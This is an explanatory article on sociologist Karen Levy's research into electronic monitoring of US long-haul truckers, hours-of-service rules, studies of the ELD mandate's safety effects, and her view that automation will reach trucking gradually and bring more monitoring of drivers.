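# Karen Levy on workplace surveillance and AI's harms to workers

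## Who Karen Levy is, and why she studied truckers

Karen Levy is an American sociologist and lawyer who studies how people use digital technology to enforce rules, especially at work. She has a law degree from Indiana University and a doctorate from Princeton, and in 2026 she was an associate professor of information science at Cornell University, according to Data & Society's page *Karen Levy*. She is also on the faculty of Cornell Law School. Her best-known work, *Data Driven* (2022), follows American long-haul truckers as electronic monitors are installed in their cabs. She also studies governments' use of algorithms, monitoring devices in nursing homes, and whether AI takes workers' jobs or shifts risks from firms to workers. Drawing in large part on conversations with truck drivers, she argues that monitoring required by law makes it easier for employers to monitor more, that AI is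 changing jobs more than it is eliminating them, and that the quality of the remaining work deserves as much attention as the number of jobs.

### The question about rules

Levy went to law school without much wanting to be a lawyer. She was interested in what rules do for a society and whether people mean them when they write them down. She moved to sociology because, as she put it in Mechanical Dolphin's *Scripturient Interview*, nobody hires a lawyer "to wax poetic about what rules are".

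Most rules are enforced loosely. New Yorkers jaywalked for decades while it was illegal, and the police seldom stopped them. Employees who want to hurt their employer without striking can "work to rule", following every regulation so strictly that work slows drastically. The tactic works only because normal business depends on people not doing that. Loose enforcement can also be unfair, since enforcers can be lenient with some people and harsh with others. A machine that records every breach removes much of this leeway. In Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), Levy said that institutions switch to machines because they expect them to be cheaper or more consistent, and then find "that there were good reasons that rules were imperfectly applied to begin with".

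As a graduate student, Levy wanted a place to watch this happen. In 2011 she heard a radio story about a federal proposal to monitor truckers' working hours electronically. She drove to a truck stop that afternoon, as she told it in New America's *In it for the Long Haul* (2022), though in the later conversation with Mechanical Dolphin she was sure only that it was the same week. Trucking suited her research because drivers routinely broke an old federal rule, and the government was about to start using a device to enforce it. The requirement did not take effect until the end of 2017, so she could study the trade before, during and after the change.

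### How she did the research

Levy did many of her early interviews in truck-stop bars, where drivers go on their breaks, because she did not want anyone to lose money by talking to her. A bartender, one of the few other women there, knew the regulars and pointed her to people worth meeting. At first Levy could not follow the drivers, so she bought a dictionary of CB radio slang. She also went to trade shows, law offices and the meetings where regulators and manufacturers argued over technical standards. She sat in with trucking-company managers who decide which technology to buy, and read many product manuals. She appeared on trucking radio shows, where callers told her things she had not known to ask about.

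Being a young white woman from Princeton, and pregnant for part of the fieldwork, shaped what Levy heard. Drivers were happy to explain their work to her, but someone at a loading yard wanted her to have a chaperone. Companies that sold monitoring devices asked her how drivers were cheating the equipment. She refused to tell them because the drivers had not confided in her for that purpose.

Research like this is good for finding out what nobody writes down, such as how a driver fudges a record and how a dispatcher lets him know that he should. It is much less useful for measuring how often these things happen. The people a bartender recommends are not a random sample of America's truckers, and a driver who has already quit over the monitoring is unlikely to be at the bar. Some of those who did talk were surely performing. Levy accepts this and treats tall tales as evidence of how truckers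 want others to see them, which is reasonable but doesn't help estimate how common a practice is. She did no statistical work on crashes herself, so her claims about safety depend on the strength of other researchers' studies. The fieldwork was all in the United States. Europe uses a different recorder, the digital tachograph, and Levy says she knows less about how things have gone there.

### What deregulation did to the job

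Until 1980 the federal government restricted entry into the trucking business and set standard freight rates. The Motor Carrier Act of that year, which President Jimmy Carter signed, largely ended both. New carriers came in, prices fell, and firms responded by cutting what they spent on drivers. Levy relies for this history on Michael Belzer, an economist and former trucker who wrote *Sweatshops on Wheels* (2000).

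Levy told Phenomenal World that a driver's yearly pay was $110,000 in 1980 and $47,000 in 2022. She did not say whether she had adjusted for inflation, but the 1980 figure must be in recent dollars, because $110,000 in 1980 money would have been about five times the median American family's income. On that reading, pay fell by more than half in real terms. Unionization fell too. About 60 percent of the industry was unionized in the early 1970s and 25 percent in the 1990s, and by 2023 the figure for truckers was about 5 percent, according to American Affairs' *Panopticons of the Interstate*, a review of Levy's book by a working trucker.

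The way carriers pay drivers matters as much as the amount. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, so a driver stuck in traffic, in a snowstorm or in the queue at a warehouse is working but often earning nothing. The industry calls the wait at a warehouse "detention time", and the shippers and receivers who cause it have little reason to shorten it because it costs them little. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist, got a commercial licence and drove for about six months. In *The Big Rig* (2016), he describes working out that one delivery would leave him parked near Columbus, Ohio, for more than 42 unpaid hours over the July 4th weekend. He had averaged a little over $130 a day the week before, but for these three days he expected just under $100, then nothing, then $50 if he was lucky.

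Truckers have no legal right to overtime pay, which would give employers a reason to care how long drivers work. Levy describes truckers as exempt from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on wages and hours, but the exemption covers only the act's overtime provisions, and the minimum wage still applies to drivers who are employees. The overtime exemption matters to her argument because a driver who is paid by the mile, with no extra pay for long hours, has to keep driving to make a living.

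Levy adopts Belzer's larger point that truckers were no less regulated after deregulation. The federal government stopped controlling prices and paid more attention to drivers' fatigue, hours and paperwork. Levy writes that the first change "compelled" the second. That may be a little strong, because federal limits on truckers' hours date from the late 1930s, long before deregulation. But deregulation did make breaking those limits more tempting, since drivers had to cover more miles to earn the same money as mileage rates fell.

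### The hours-of-service rules

The hours-of-service rules are the federal limits on how long a truck driver may drive and work before resting. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, sets them. For drivers who haul freight, FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* gives these main limits:

| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Driving | At most 11 hours, after 10 consecutive hours off duty |
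| Working day | No driving after the 14th consecutive hour since coming on duty |
| Break | 30 minutes without driving after 8 hours of driving |
| Working week | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8; 34 consecutive hours off resets the count |

Truckers complain most about the 14-hour limit. A driver who starts work at 6 a.m. must stop driving by 8 p.m., and a nap or a long lunch does not ordinarily move that deadline. The National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulation* explains that loading and unloading count as on-duty time. If a warehouse keeps the driver on duty at the dock for five hours, at most nine hours remain for driving, two fewer than the rules would otherwise allow. The driver waits without pay and then has less of the day left to earn money.

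A driver with a bunk in the cab can split the ten hours of rest into two periods, one of at least seven hours in the bunk and the other of at least two, and neither counts against the 14 hours. Bad weather or unexpected traffic can extend both the driving limit and the 14-hour window by up to two hours. FMCSA last revised the rules in *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020), which mostly loosened them. For example, the half-hour break is now due after eight hours of driving rather than eight hours on duty.

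The limits did not change in 2025 or 2026, though the agency is testing looser ones. In September 2025 FMCSA (2025) proposed a trial in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock for up to three hours a day, possibly including detention time. A pause would give drivers back some of their driving time, but it would not pay them for the wait. A second trial would let drivers divide their ten hours of rest more freely, as long as one part included five consecutive hours in the bunk. Nine drivers tried each scheme in the spring and summer of 2026, and FMCSA (2026) plans to enrol 256 in each when the full trials begin in 2027. In October the agency published its plans for collecting the drivers' data, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *Rethinking the clock*. FMCSA also sensibly intends to watch the shippers during the trial, in case warehouses respond to the pause by keeping drivers longer.

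### Paper logs and the device that replaced them

For decades, drivers recorded their own hours by drawing lines on a printed grid each day to show when they were driving, doing other work, in the bunk or off duty. The grid wasn't connected to the truck, so a driver could record a five-hour wait at a dock as rest, cut two hours from a long run, or keep a second logbook for inspectors. An inspector who suspected a false log had to compare it with fuel receipts and other papers to find times when the records put the truck in two different places.

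Everyone in the business knew about this, and carriers often benefited from it. Levy was surprised by how far companies tolerated or even encouraged their drivers' rule-breaking when freight had to move. She does not deny that the falsification was widespread or that tired truckers are dangerous, but she disagrees about why they were tired. "Truckers weren't tired because they were able to falsify their logbooks", she writes in a passage that the American Affairs reviewer quotes; they were tired because the industry was set up so that they had to break the rules. On this view, accurate logs would give the government a better record of overwork but would not change its causes.

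Proposals for an electronic log date from 1988. Congress ordered one in 2012, and FMCSA issued the final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, on December 16, 2015. The devices became compulsory on December 18, 2017, but carriers with an older kind of recorder could keep it until December 16, 2019.

An electronic logging device, or ELD, connects to the truck's engine and logs driving time automatically. It also records the date, time, location, engine hours and miles, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking explained when the requirement was new. Drivers still enter the other categories by hand, so they can still record a wait at a dock as rest. FMCSA requires manufacturers to certify and register their devices. It also forbids carriers to use the data to harass drivers, which its *ELD Rule Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) lists among the key requirements.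 The rule did not change the hours limits. In a leaflet on the rule, the agency forecast that the devices would save $570 million a year through fewer crashes.

Not every truck has an electronic logging device. In 2026 FMCSA reaffirmed an exemption for trucks from before the 2000 model year, listed in *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026). Cheating also continued after the move from paper logs. In November 2026 the agency removed 133 devices from its register in a crackdown on illegal logging of drivers' hours, the most it had ever removed at once, as Lockridge (2026) reported in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. The carriers' main trade association responded by asking for a different way of approving devices.

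### Why drivers took it personally

When Levy asked truckers why they had chosen the job, they repeatedly told her that they did not want someone looking over their shoulder. Trucking is by most measures a bad job, dangerous, exhausting and poorly paid for the hours, but drivers' control over how they do it makes up for this. They choose their route, when to leave, and whether to drive through a storm or pull over. Levy's summary of *Data Driven* says trucking is "not just an occupation, it's an identity". Drivers who had driven millions of miles safely told her that monitors in the cab made them feel like criminals or children.

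Levy at first enjoyed the cowboy side of trucking, the songs and the swagger, and took it more or less at face value. Then a driver told her that the work is frightening, and that truckers take on the attitude because they have to do the work anyway to pay the bills at home. Levy treats masculinity as central to trucking culture, but the American Affairs reviewer argues that the center was a man's independence, and that monitoring has left very little of it. He also thinks she relies too much on money and business relationships to explain why drivers dodge the devices even when it means working harder. Sometimes, he writes, a driver just wants to get home sooner, or to resist on principle.

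Long-haul drivers also sleep in their cabs, often for weeks at a stretch. In a 2016 court challenge, an association of independent truckers argued that because drivers live in their cabs, a recorder there amounts to a government search restricted by the Fourth Amendment. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the argument because trucking is a closely regulated industry, and the government has more freedom to inspect such industries.

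## How a rule about tired drivers led to closer control by employers

The independent truckers who went to court in 2016 were worried about the government monitoring them in their cabs. Levy is more worried about monitoring by employers and other companies. The government's own monitoring is "actually not so extensive", she told Phenomenal World, but it gave those companies a basis for adding their own.

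### From the logbook to the dispatcher's screen

Levy's argument starts with the legal requirement that carriers buy a recorder for each truck, whatever they think of monitoring. Once the hardware is installed, recording other things costs very little extra. Manufacturers often sell the hours log as part of a "fleet management system" that also tracks speed, fuel use, hard braking and whether the driver has left the recommended route. Some add cameras that detect drooping eyelids.

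In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy compares the ELD mandate to an order that every worker carry a phone that makes calls. Hardly anyone sells a phone that only makes calls, so everybody would end up with a smartphone, with its camera and GPS. Regulators expected many firms to comply by buying systems that did more than the rule required, and they based some of their cost and benefit estimates on those systems.

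With a paper log, a dispatcher mostly learned how a driver had spent the day by phoning or by reading the log afterwards. With a networked recorder, the dispatcher can see at once that a truck has stopped. Ari Waldman, a law professor who reviewed the book in Jotwell, cites an exchange in which a company messaged a sleeping driver for 90 minutes, sometimes at one-minute intervals. "Why aren't you rolling?" the company wrote. "You have hours". This meant that the law still allowed the driver to drive. The driver answered that there was a bad storm, and three minutes later the company replied that the Weather Channel showed a small rain shower. The law sets a maximum number of driving hours, but this dispatcher treated it as the number the driver was required to work.

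It is hard to know how common such exchanges are. Zephyr Teachout (2022), a law professor who reviewed the book for *The American Prospect*, cites a survey in which almost a third of drivers said someone had woken them and told them to drive, and two-thirds said they had been told to drive longer. She also says companies use the data to rank drivers, shame the slow ones and discipline them. She adds that nobody knows to what extent firms also set pay individually for each driver, though the technology makes it possible.

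The government required hours logs in order to keep tired drivers off the road, but the logs are also useful to managers, even without the extra sensors. One vendor, Omnitracs, sold a model that searched hours data for signs that a driver was about to quit, according to a passage of the book that American Affairs quotes. *Utilization of the American Truck Driver* (2020), an MIT project, applied machine learning to six months of raw logs to find ways for management to "control and improve driver utilization".

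Other companies want the data too, in what the trucking press called a "gold rush". Insurers can use it to judge risk, and firms that sell overnight parking can use it to find drivers who will soon need a space.

Levy uses the term "surveillance interoperability" to describe how government, employers and other firms support and extend one another's monitoring. Their systems fit together technically because they share a device. They fit together legally because the mandate gives employers' monitoring a basis in law, and economically because it gives firms a business reason to buy more monitoring. Large carriers backed the mandate partly because they could bear its cost more easily than their small competitors. Levy adds a cultural side, since the ELD brings monitoring by police, bosses and insurers together in the cab of someone who took the job to get away from supervision.

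Sharing a system can also help drivers. In December 2022, Virginia's transportation department began sending warnings about weather restrictions and congestion to electronic logging devices (ELDs) and phones in truck cabs. VTRC's *Evaluation of A Truck In-Cab Alert System* (2025) examines the program.

Levy's argument is weakest on how much of the monitoring the mandate caused. Many of the largest carriers had chosen to install electronic logs years earlier. The American Affairs reviewer remembers typing messages for his father on a satellite terminal in a truck in 1993. An owner-operator with one truck has no manager to do the ranking, although a carrier that the driver hauls for may want the data. So the law probably made the most difference at small and medium-sized fleets that employed drivers and had not yet bought a system. Levy shows convincingly how such a fleet gets from logging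 hours to monitoring everything, but her interviews can't show how many fleets did so because of the law. That would require comparing what fleets bought before and after it.

To remedy this, Levy suggests unbundling the technology. She borrows the idea of a "governance seam" from the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Brett Frischmann, who propose separating parts of a system so that data doesn't flow freely between them. A carrier would then have a device that only logged hours for inspectors. Regulators discussed a limit of this kind for trucking but did not adopt one. It also would not have affected the large fleets that were monitoring drivers by choice.

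### What the slack in the rule was for

Levy does not think all rule-breaking is good. In her book she writes that the "wiggle-room" around a rule lets people negotiate and keep business moving, "for both good and ill". An invented example using the real hours-of-service limits shows both.

A driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. and spends the next five hours on duty at a dock. At 11 a.m. the driver still has 600 miles to go. At an average of 60 mph the trip takes 10 hours, which is within the 11-hour driving limit. But the 14-hour window closes at 8 p.m., so only 9 hours remain. The driver can either stop 60 miles short or average about 67 mph (600 ÷ 9). The compulsory half-hour break after eight hours of driving leaves only 8.5 hours at the wheel, which raises the required average to about 71 mph.

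With a paper log, the driver could write that the day started at 11 a.m. and count the wait as the end of the previous night's rest. Driving at 60 mph and taking a break, the driver would arrive at 9:30 p.m. with a log that looked legal. An ELD records that the truck moved early that morning, so the driver cannot shift the start of the day. The device does not physically stop the truck at 8 p.m., but it shows any driving after that as a violation.

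Falsifying the log is dangerous because the driver would still be driving more than 15 hours after starting work. An honest log can also lead to danger if the driver speeds to make up the time. Waldman argues that a driver with roughly ten hours to finish a trip will drive more safely than one who must arrive in exactly ten.

The federal trial of a pause in the 14-hour clock is aimed at this problem. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) confirms that on-duty time at a pickup or delivery can count towards the pause. A full three-hour pause would let the driver in the example keep driving until 11 p.m. and arrive legally at 60 mph. FMCSA proposed a pause in 2019 but left it out of the 2020 rules.

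Levy cares more about the unpaid wait itself. She told Phenomenal World that people often use technology as a "digital band-aid" to avoid facing a deeper problem. Monitoring manages truckers' tiredness without changing the work or pay that causes it. She sees the same thing in nursing homes, where families put cameras in relatives' rooms because they don't trust homes that are short of money and staff. Her preferred solution for trucking is to pay drivers for all their working time. She said in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* that many drivers also named waiting time and low pay as the industry's real problems.

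A study of more than 40,000 carriers offers some support for paying drivers more. It found that higher pay was associated with safer roads, but only under certain labor-market conditions, according to *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads*, an announcement from Bowling Green State University. Paying drivers for waiting time might also make less difference than expected. Teachout estimates that drivers lose up to $1.3 billion a year in earnings at docks. Averaged over the two million long-haul truckers she counts, that is up to $650 each, though some must lose much more than others.

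The band-aid argument also doesn't show that the government was wrong to want honest logs. A driver who has been awake for 20 hours is an immediate danger, however much the industry's pay structure contributed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, had been asking for automatic recorders for more than 29 years when the rule came, according to its *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016). Congress could have required the recorders and reformed pay as well. Whether the recorders were worth having by themselves depends on how they affected crashes.

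### What happened to crashes

The government forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), in the *Journal of Operations Management*, is the main test of that forecast. The researchers used about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large carriers that had adopted electronic logs early served as the control group, since the mandate changed little for them. The researchers tested whether small carriers, which had mostly waited until the law forced them to adopt the logs, changed more than the large ones after December 2017.

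One-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 percent. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a criminology term for switching from an offense that is being monitored to another one. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott attributed the rise to the mandate cutting productivity, which meant drivers had to work faster. The driver in the example who averages 71 mph is doing this.

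The three researchers also published raw counts from an earlier version of the work, in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. These compare roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018, before any statistical adjustment:

| Carriers | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 43.4%, from 248 to 356 | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Roughly the same pattern as owner-operators |
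| Large carriers | Up 6.5% | Slight fall, statistically insignificant |

Part of the rise in crashes could have come from more small carriers on the road or more miles per truck. The researchers tried to allow for this with an index of freight shipments and federal registration data, but neither directly measures the miles small carriers drove. After these adjustments, small carriers' crashes still did not fall relative to large carriers', and "may have increased". The data also end less than nine months after the mandate began and only five months after strict enforcement started. Drivers might have found safer ways to adjust later.

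The study found no gain in safety. This is a weaker result than finding that the devices made the roads less safe, but some of Levy's readers have confused the two. Waldman, for example, writes that the policy made the roads more dangerous. Teachout's statement that safety "stayed the same or declined" is closer to the evidence. The American Affairs reviewer says that the mandate met none of its stated objectives, which overlooks the large improvement in compliance with the hours rules.

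Levy rightly says there is "little evidence" that the ELD achieved its safety goals. She also mentions that deaths in truck crashes reached a thirty-year high, but this is much weaker evidence about the mandate, because national totals also move with the economy and the amount of freight on the road. CDLLife's *ELD mandate only increased trucker deaths & fatal crashes, multiple studies show* reports an 11 percent rise in large-truck crashes between 2017 and 2019, which can't support its headline for the same reason. Nearly 5,000 people a year were dying in crashes involving large trucks at the time, so even if the mandate had saved the 26 lives the government forecast, nobody could have seen the effect in the total.

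A study done for FMCSA before the mandate by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute did find that trucks with electronic logs had 11.7 percent fewer preventable crashes than trucks without them, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The independent truckers' association objected that the researchers had counted every kind of crash except those the devices were supposed to prevent. A bigger problem is that carriers could then choose whether to use the devices, and a company that buys safety equipment early probably does other things to prevent crashes too. Scott and colleagues studied carriers that the law required to use them, so their work is the better guide to the mandate. The government could not confirm that the mandate had improved safety, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

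Levy suspects that monitoring also makes trucking less safe by pushing out experienced drivers, who resent it most and tend to have the best records. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. A 2018 House resolution called for a study of how many drivers had quit because of the ELD, but it died in committee.

The federal government has since withdrawn a proposed rule that would have required speed limiters on heavy vehicles, saying that slow trucks in fast traffic were a hazard, according to FMCSA's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026). Limiters would have stopped some drivers from speeding when they were short of time, but would not have eased the time pressure on them.

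### Resistance, with and without the boss

Drivers have evaded the hours rules for as long as the rules have existed, as the historian Marc Levinson points out in *'Data Driven' Review*, but the ELD changed their methods. Levy found that inspectors had lost an advantage, because they could take a paper logbook away and study it while the driver waited, but often had to climb into the cab to read an ELD. Some did not know how to work the many different models and gave the screen only a quick look. Drivers noticed, and some without an ELD put a sticker on the truck saying it had one, hoping that the officer wouldn't check. When officers did inspect an ELD, the driver often had to help them use it, and the two could end up united in their annoyance at it.

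Other drivers tampered with the equipment, which probably got some of them fired. Breaking the rules is safer with the company's help. Carriers have edited logs through a back door, or encouraged drivers to record work trips as "personal conveyance", a category for private use of the truck. Levy expects resistance to last, partly because it suits the companies.

Events in 2026 support her argument. Drivers at Extra Mile International, a fleet of 200 trucks, said in sworn statements that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours, according to CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026). When FMCSA removed a record 133 devices that November, it alleged that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and add false rest periods while the truck was on the road. Lockridge reported that some logs listed speeds of up to 130 mph to make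 the driving time look shorter. Such editing falsifies the government's record but need not stop the employer from seeing where the truck is, so a driver can end up working the longer hours that paper logs allowed without the privacy they gave.

Such products got onto the federal register because manufacturers could certify their own devices. FMCSA now checks a manufacturer's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device before listing it, as FleetOwner's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting for truck drivers* (2025) explains, and the carriers' association wants independent certification. The agency is also preparing broader changes to the ELD rules, according to Trucksafe. The new checks concern the accuracy of the logs and don't limit what employers may do with accurate ones.

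Organized resistance is rarer. Truckers share tips at truck stops and on message boards, but Levy found none who were excited about collective action.

### Offices and unions

Levy calls truckers the canary in the coal mine for other workers. A short review in the British magazine *Prospect* found this persuasive but called the book "library-bound", an odd criticism given that Levy did so much of her research in truck-stop bars. The metaphor is slightly off, because the canary is supposed to go first, and Levy herself says that trucking is in some ways catching up with warehouses and other low-wage workplaces, where bosses could always watch people more easily. Truckers do show that distance from the boss no longer protects workers from being watched.

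Her argument applies most directly to industries where the law already requires records. She names finance and agriculture, and banks monitor their staff to prevent insider trading. Most office employers have no such requirement, but they can still gain similar control over workers, because a firm that has bought software for email and meetings can often get reports on its employees' activity for little extra money.

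Monitoring reports are likely to be worse for office workers than for truckers, because miles driven are at least a fair measure of what a trucker produces. Software can count an office worker's emails but not her ideas, and it records no activity whether she spends the afternoon thinking or sleeping. If she knows that her manager sees the count, she has a reason to send more emails. This would be an office version of offense displacement, but the trucking study is only suggestive about office work. Other research has found that monitoring reduces absenteeism and fraud, and that it sometimes improves untracked behavior.

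Workers might also use the records to their advantage. A union could use them to prove unpaid hours or an unsafe pace of work. Levy said in a 2023 interview that this is only a silver lining, and trucking gives her view some support. Before the mandate, the government and large fleets told drivers that the data would help with long waits at docks and the shortage of parking. The American Affairs reviewer says that parking is still scarce, the waits have got longer and drivers almost never get paid for them. Records of the delays have not been enough without someone to bargain over them, and hardly any long-haul truckers have a union.

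## Her case against the prediction that robots will soon replace truckers

In the 2010s many forecasters thought truckers' jobs would soon disappear. Levy collects their forecasts in *RoboTruckers*, a 2021 draft of chapter 7 of *Data Driven*. The best-known came from the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, who in 2013 put 47 percent of US employment at risk of automation within about 20 years and gave truck driving a risk score of about 79 percent. In 2016 the White House estimated that self-driving vehicles would threaten or substantially alter 1.3 to 1.7 million heavy-truck jobs. Goldman Sachs expected trucking to lose about 300,000 jobs a year, and the International Transport Forum thought demand for drivers in the US and Europe could fall by 50 to 70 percent by 2030.

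The 79 percent figure is the estimated chance that technology could do the job, not the share of truckers who would be out of work. Frey and Osborne said that labor costs, regulation and public resistance would affect how many jobs were actually lost. The White House figure includes drivers whose jobs would change but not disappear, and it leaves out any new jobs.

Estimates also depend heavily on the method. A 2016 working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put only 9 percent of jobs at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had rated whole occupations, while the OECD's researchers used a survey in which workers reported their tasks. Many people in occupations rated high-risk spent time on tasks that would be hard to automate.

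### "A slope, not a cliff"

Levy makes a similar argument about truckers. She doesn't think their jobs are safe, and the draft calls unemployment "a real threat", but she disagrees about the speed of the change. She expects driverless trucks to arrive on "a slope, not a cliff". The American Affairs reviewer says the published book keeps this image and thinks it is perfect.

One reason is that truckers do much more than drive. They inspect the truck twice a day, keep refrigerated food cold, secure loads, make repairs, deal with paperwork and inch through warehouse queues. Levy compares them with bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived because they moved into selling and customer service. Teller jobs have since fallen a lot as customers moved to online banking, which weakens the comparison. Other workers could also take over the tasks that remain. If a warehouse worker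 checks the straps on a load, for example, that task still employs someone, but it doesn't preserve the long-haul driver's job.

Levy also argues that some knowledge can't be written down as rules. She takes this from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who pointed out that nobody learns to drive by studying the theory of the motorcar. Drivers also know when to bend a rule, and she thinks machines may never fully acquire that judgment.

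Polanyi's point is her weakest argument, and her own draft contains the reply. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought truck driving was safe from computers because it involves constant surprises. Karen Levy explains that machine learning undermined this reasoning, because a program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to spell out the procedure. Machine learning undermines Polanyi's point in the same way, since a computer can learn to merge into heavy traffic from a very large number of merges, even if a trucker can't explain how to do it.

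Her remaining reasons concern law, public trust and the way the industry works. In a 2017 poll, 69 percent of Americans thought riding in a self-driving car sounded risky. Federal rules assume that a truck has a driver, who must wear a seatbelt and check the cargo every three hours or 150 miles. State rules differ, and a truck allowed in Illinois and Ohio but not in Indiana, which lies between them, would be of little use. Unions and railroads have reasons to fight any change. The industry would also need transfer yards and a different way of paying people.

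These obstacles can all delay driverless trucks, but they don't rule them out. Companies also have a strong incentive to automate, because the driver accounts for about 35 percent of a truck's operating cost, according to American Affairs.

### The handoff

Levy describes three ways for people and machines to share the work. In one, the "handoff", the truck drives itself when conditions are good and the trucker takes over when it can't. A former product manager at Otto, a self-driving truck company, imagined drivers using the free time to nap, learn a second trade or run a business.

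Engineers grade self-driving vehicles from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where nobody ever needs to drive. At Level 2, the vehicle steers and brakes while a person watches the road. At Level 3, the vehicle also monitors the road, but the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the vehicle can handle most conditions even if the person doesn't take over. The handoff model applies to Levels 2 and 3, where the person can't nap.

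The machine gives up control when something unusual has happened, which is when driving is hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Operators who rarely do a job by hand get worse at it, but must step in when the job calls for more skill than usual.

They also stop paying attention. In 1948 Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and press a button whenever it jumped further than normal. After half an hour they were 10 to 15 percent less likely to notice the jumps. Later researchers found that people in automated vehicles showed signs of tiredness and distraction after ten minutes.

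The draft says a driver might have only a fraction of a second to react. The published book adds a federal study, cited by American Affairs, in which people took up to 17 seconds to regain control. At 65 mph a truck travels about 1,600 feet in that time.

The handoff doesn't make much business sense either, because the company pays for the technology and still has to pay the driver. Aldo Geuna, an economist at the University of Turin, commented on Levy's draft in slides also titled *RoboTruckers*. He put the employer's view as "if you sleep why should I pay you", then pointed out that the driver doesn't get to sleep. He added that people forget some skills faster than others. They can go back to cycling at once after a break, for example, but will cook badly for a while if they have stopped cooking.

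### Network coordination

The second model avoids sudden handoffs by dividing the route. The truck drives itself along the highway, and people drive the first and last few miles, where there are pedestrians, junctions and crowded loading yards. Uber announced a plan like this in 2018, with transfer hubs around the country.

Levy saw advantages for drivers. They would work near home, sleep in their own beds and avoid the long highway stretches that wear them out. But most truckers are paid by the mile, and nearly all the miles are on the highway.

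A driver paid $0.60 a mile would earn $300 on a 500-mile haul. If the truck drove itself for 460 highway miles, the people driving the other 40 miles at the two ends would share $24. If their work took four hours in total, including queues and paperwork, they would earn $6 an hour, less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. To get anyone to do this work, a company would have to pay for time instead of distance, a reform Levy has long wanted. She thought Uber might be powerful enough to bring it about.

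Uber closed its truck division in July 2018, months after the announcement. Levy concluded in the draft that this ended "any serious hope" of network coordination in the near future. Geuna, also doubtful, thought the trucks would need their own lanes, wondered who would pay for them, and asked whether the result wouldn't just be a railway.

### Hybridization

Levy's third model, hybridization, is the one she thought truckers were already living with. The driver stays in the seat and the company attaches machines to the driver's body, or points them at it. The draft lists many of these products:

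- The SmartCap is a baseball cap that reads brain waves for signs of tiredness.
- Optalert's glasses time the driver's blinks and produce a fatigue score.
- Maven Machines' headset records how often the driver checks the mirrors.
- Seeing Machines' camera watches the eyelids and head. If the driver's eyes close or wander for too long, it sounds an alarm, sends a video to the boss and can shake the seat.

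Levy writes that AI in trucking "doesn't kick you out of the cab" but texts the driver's boss and spouse, flashes lights and "gooses your backside". Teachout quotes this sentence from the published book, and it is also in the 2021 draft. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, again called *RoboTruckers*, Levy describes the experience as "compelled hybridization".

Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline proposed the word "cyborg" in 1960 for astronauts whose bodies scientists would adapt to living in space, leaving the astronauts freer to explore. Levy argues that the trucker's version of the cyborg instead gives more control to the manager.

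Some of this equipment could help the person wearing it. Mercedes was working on a vest that would stop the truck if the driver had a heart attack, which most people would want. Geuna said he had always seen sensors in vehicles as a business opportunity, such as offering drivers a health check while they sat in the car, and had not appreciated the "dark" side until he read Levy. He was conceding her point more than objecting to it, but his example raises the question of who receives the data, since a health reading that goes only to the driver is very different from one that goes to a dispatcher.

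Drivers have resisted the cameras with some success. The American Affairs reviewer says some carriers removed them because so many drivers would quit or refuse to apply. But Levy expects the pressure to continue, and one carrier's safety director told a trade magazine that insurers would mandate cameras before the government did.

She also argues that automation increases monitoring, since a vehicle that needs a person on standby needs some way to keep that person awake. General Motors' hands-free system, for example, tracks drivers' eyes. Her argument is convincing for Levels 2 and 3. It doesn't apply to a truck with nobody in it, though a company could still monitor the staff who supervise the truck remotely.

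### Trucks without drivers

In December 2022, Levy told Adams and Leeson that autonomous vehicles were "nowhere close" to being able to replace human workers (*Truckers aren't too enthused about an AI revolution*, 2022). Less than three years later, the company Aurora was carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks.

The operation was tiny at first. In the autumn of 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks in regular service and had passed 100,000 driverless miles, according to Trucking Dive (2025). It had also opened a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, a trip of about 600 miles that human drivers struggle to finish in a day.

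In February 2026 Aurora (2026) announced that it was expanding to ten routes and expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Its early trucks still carried an observer, and it planned to start running trucks without one in the second quarter. It also reported 250,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its system. That record is encouraging but provides little evidence about the worst crashes, because large trucks have a fatal crash less than once in 50 million miles.

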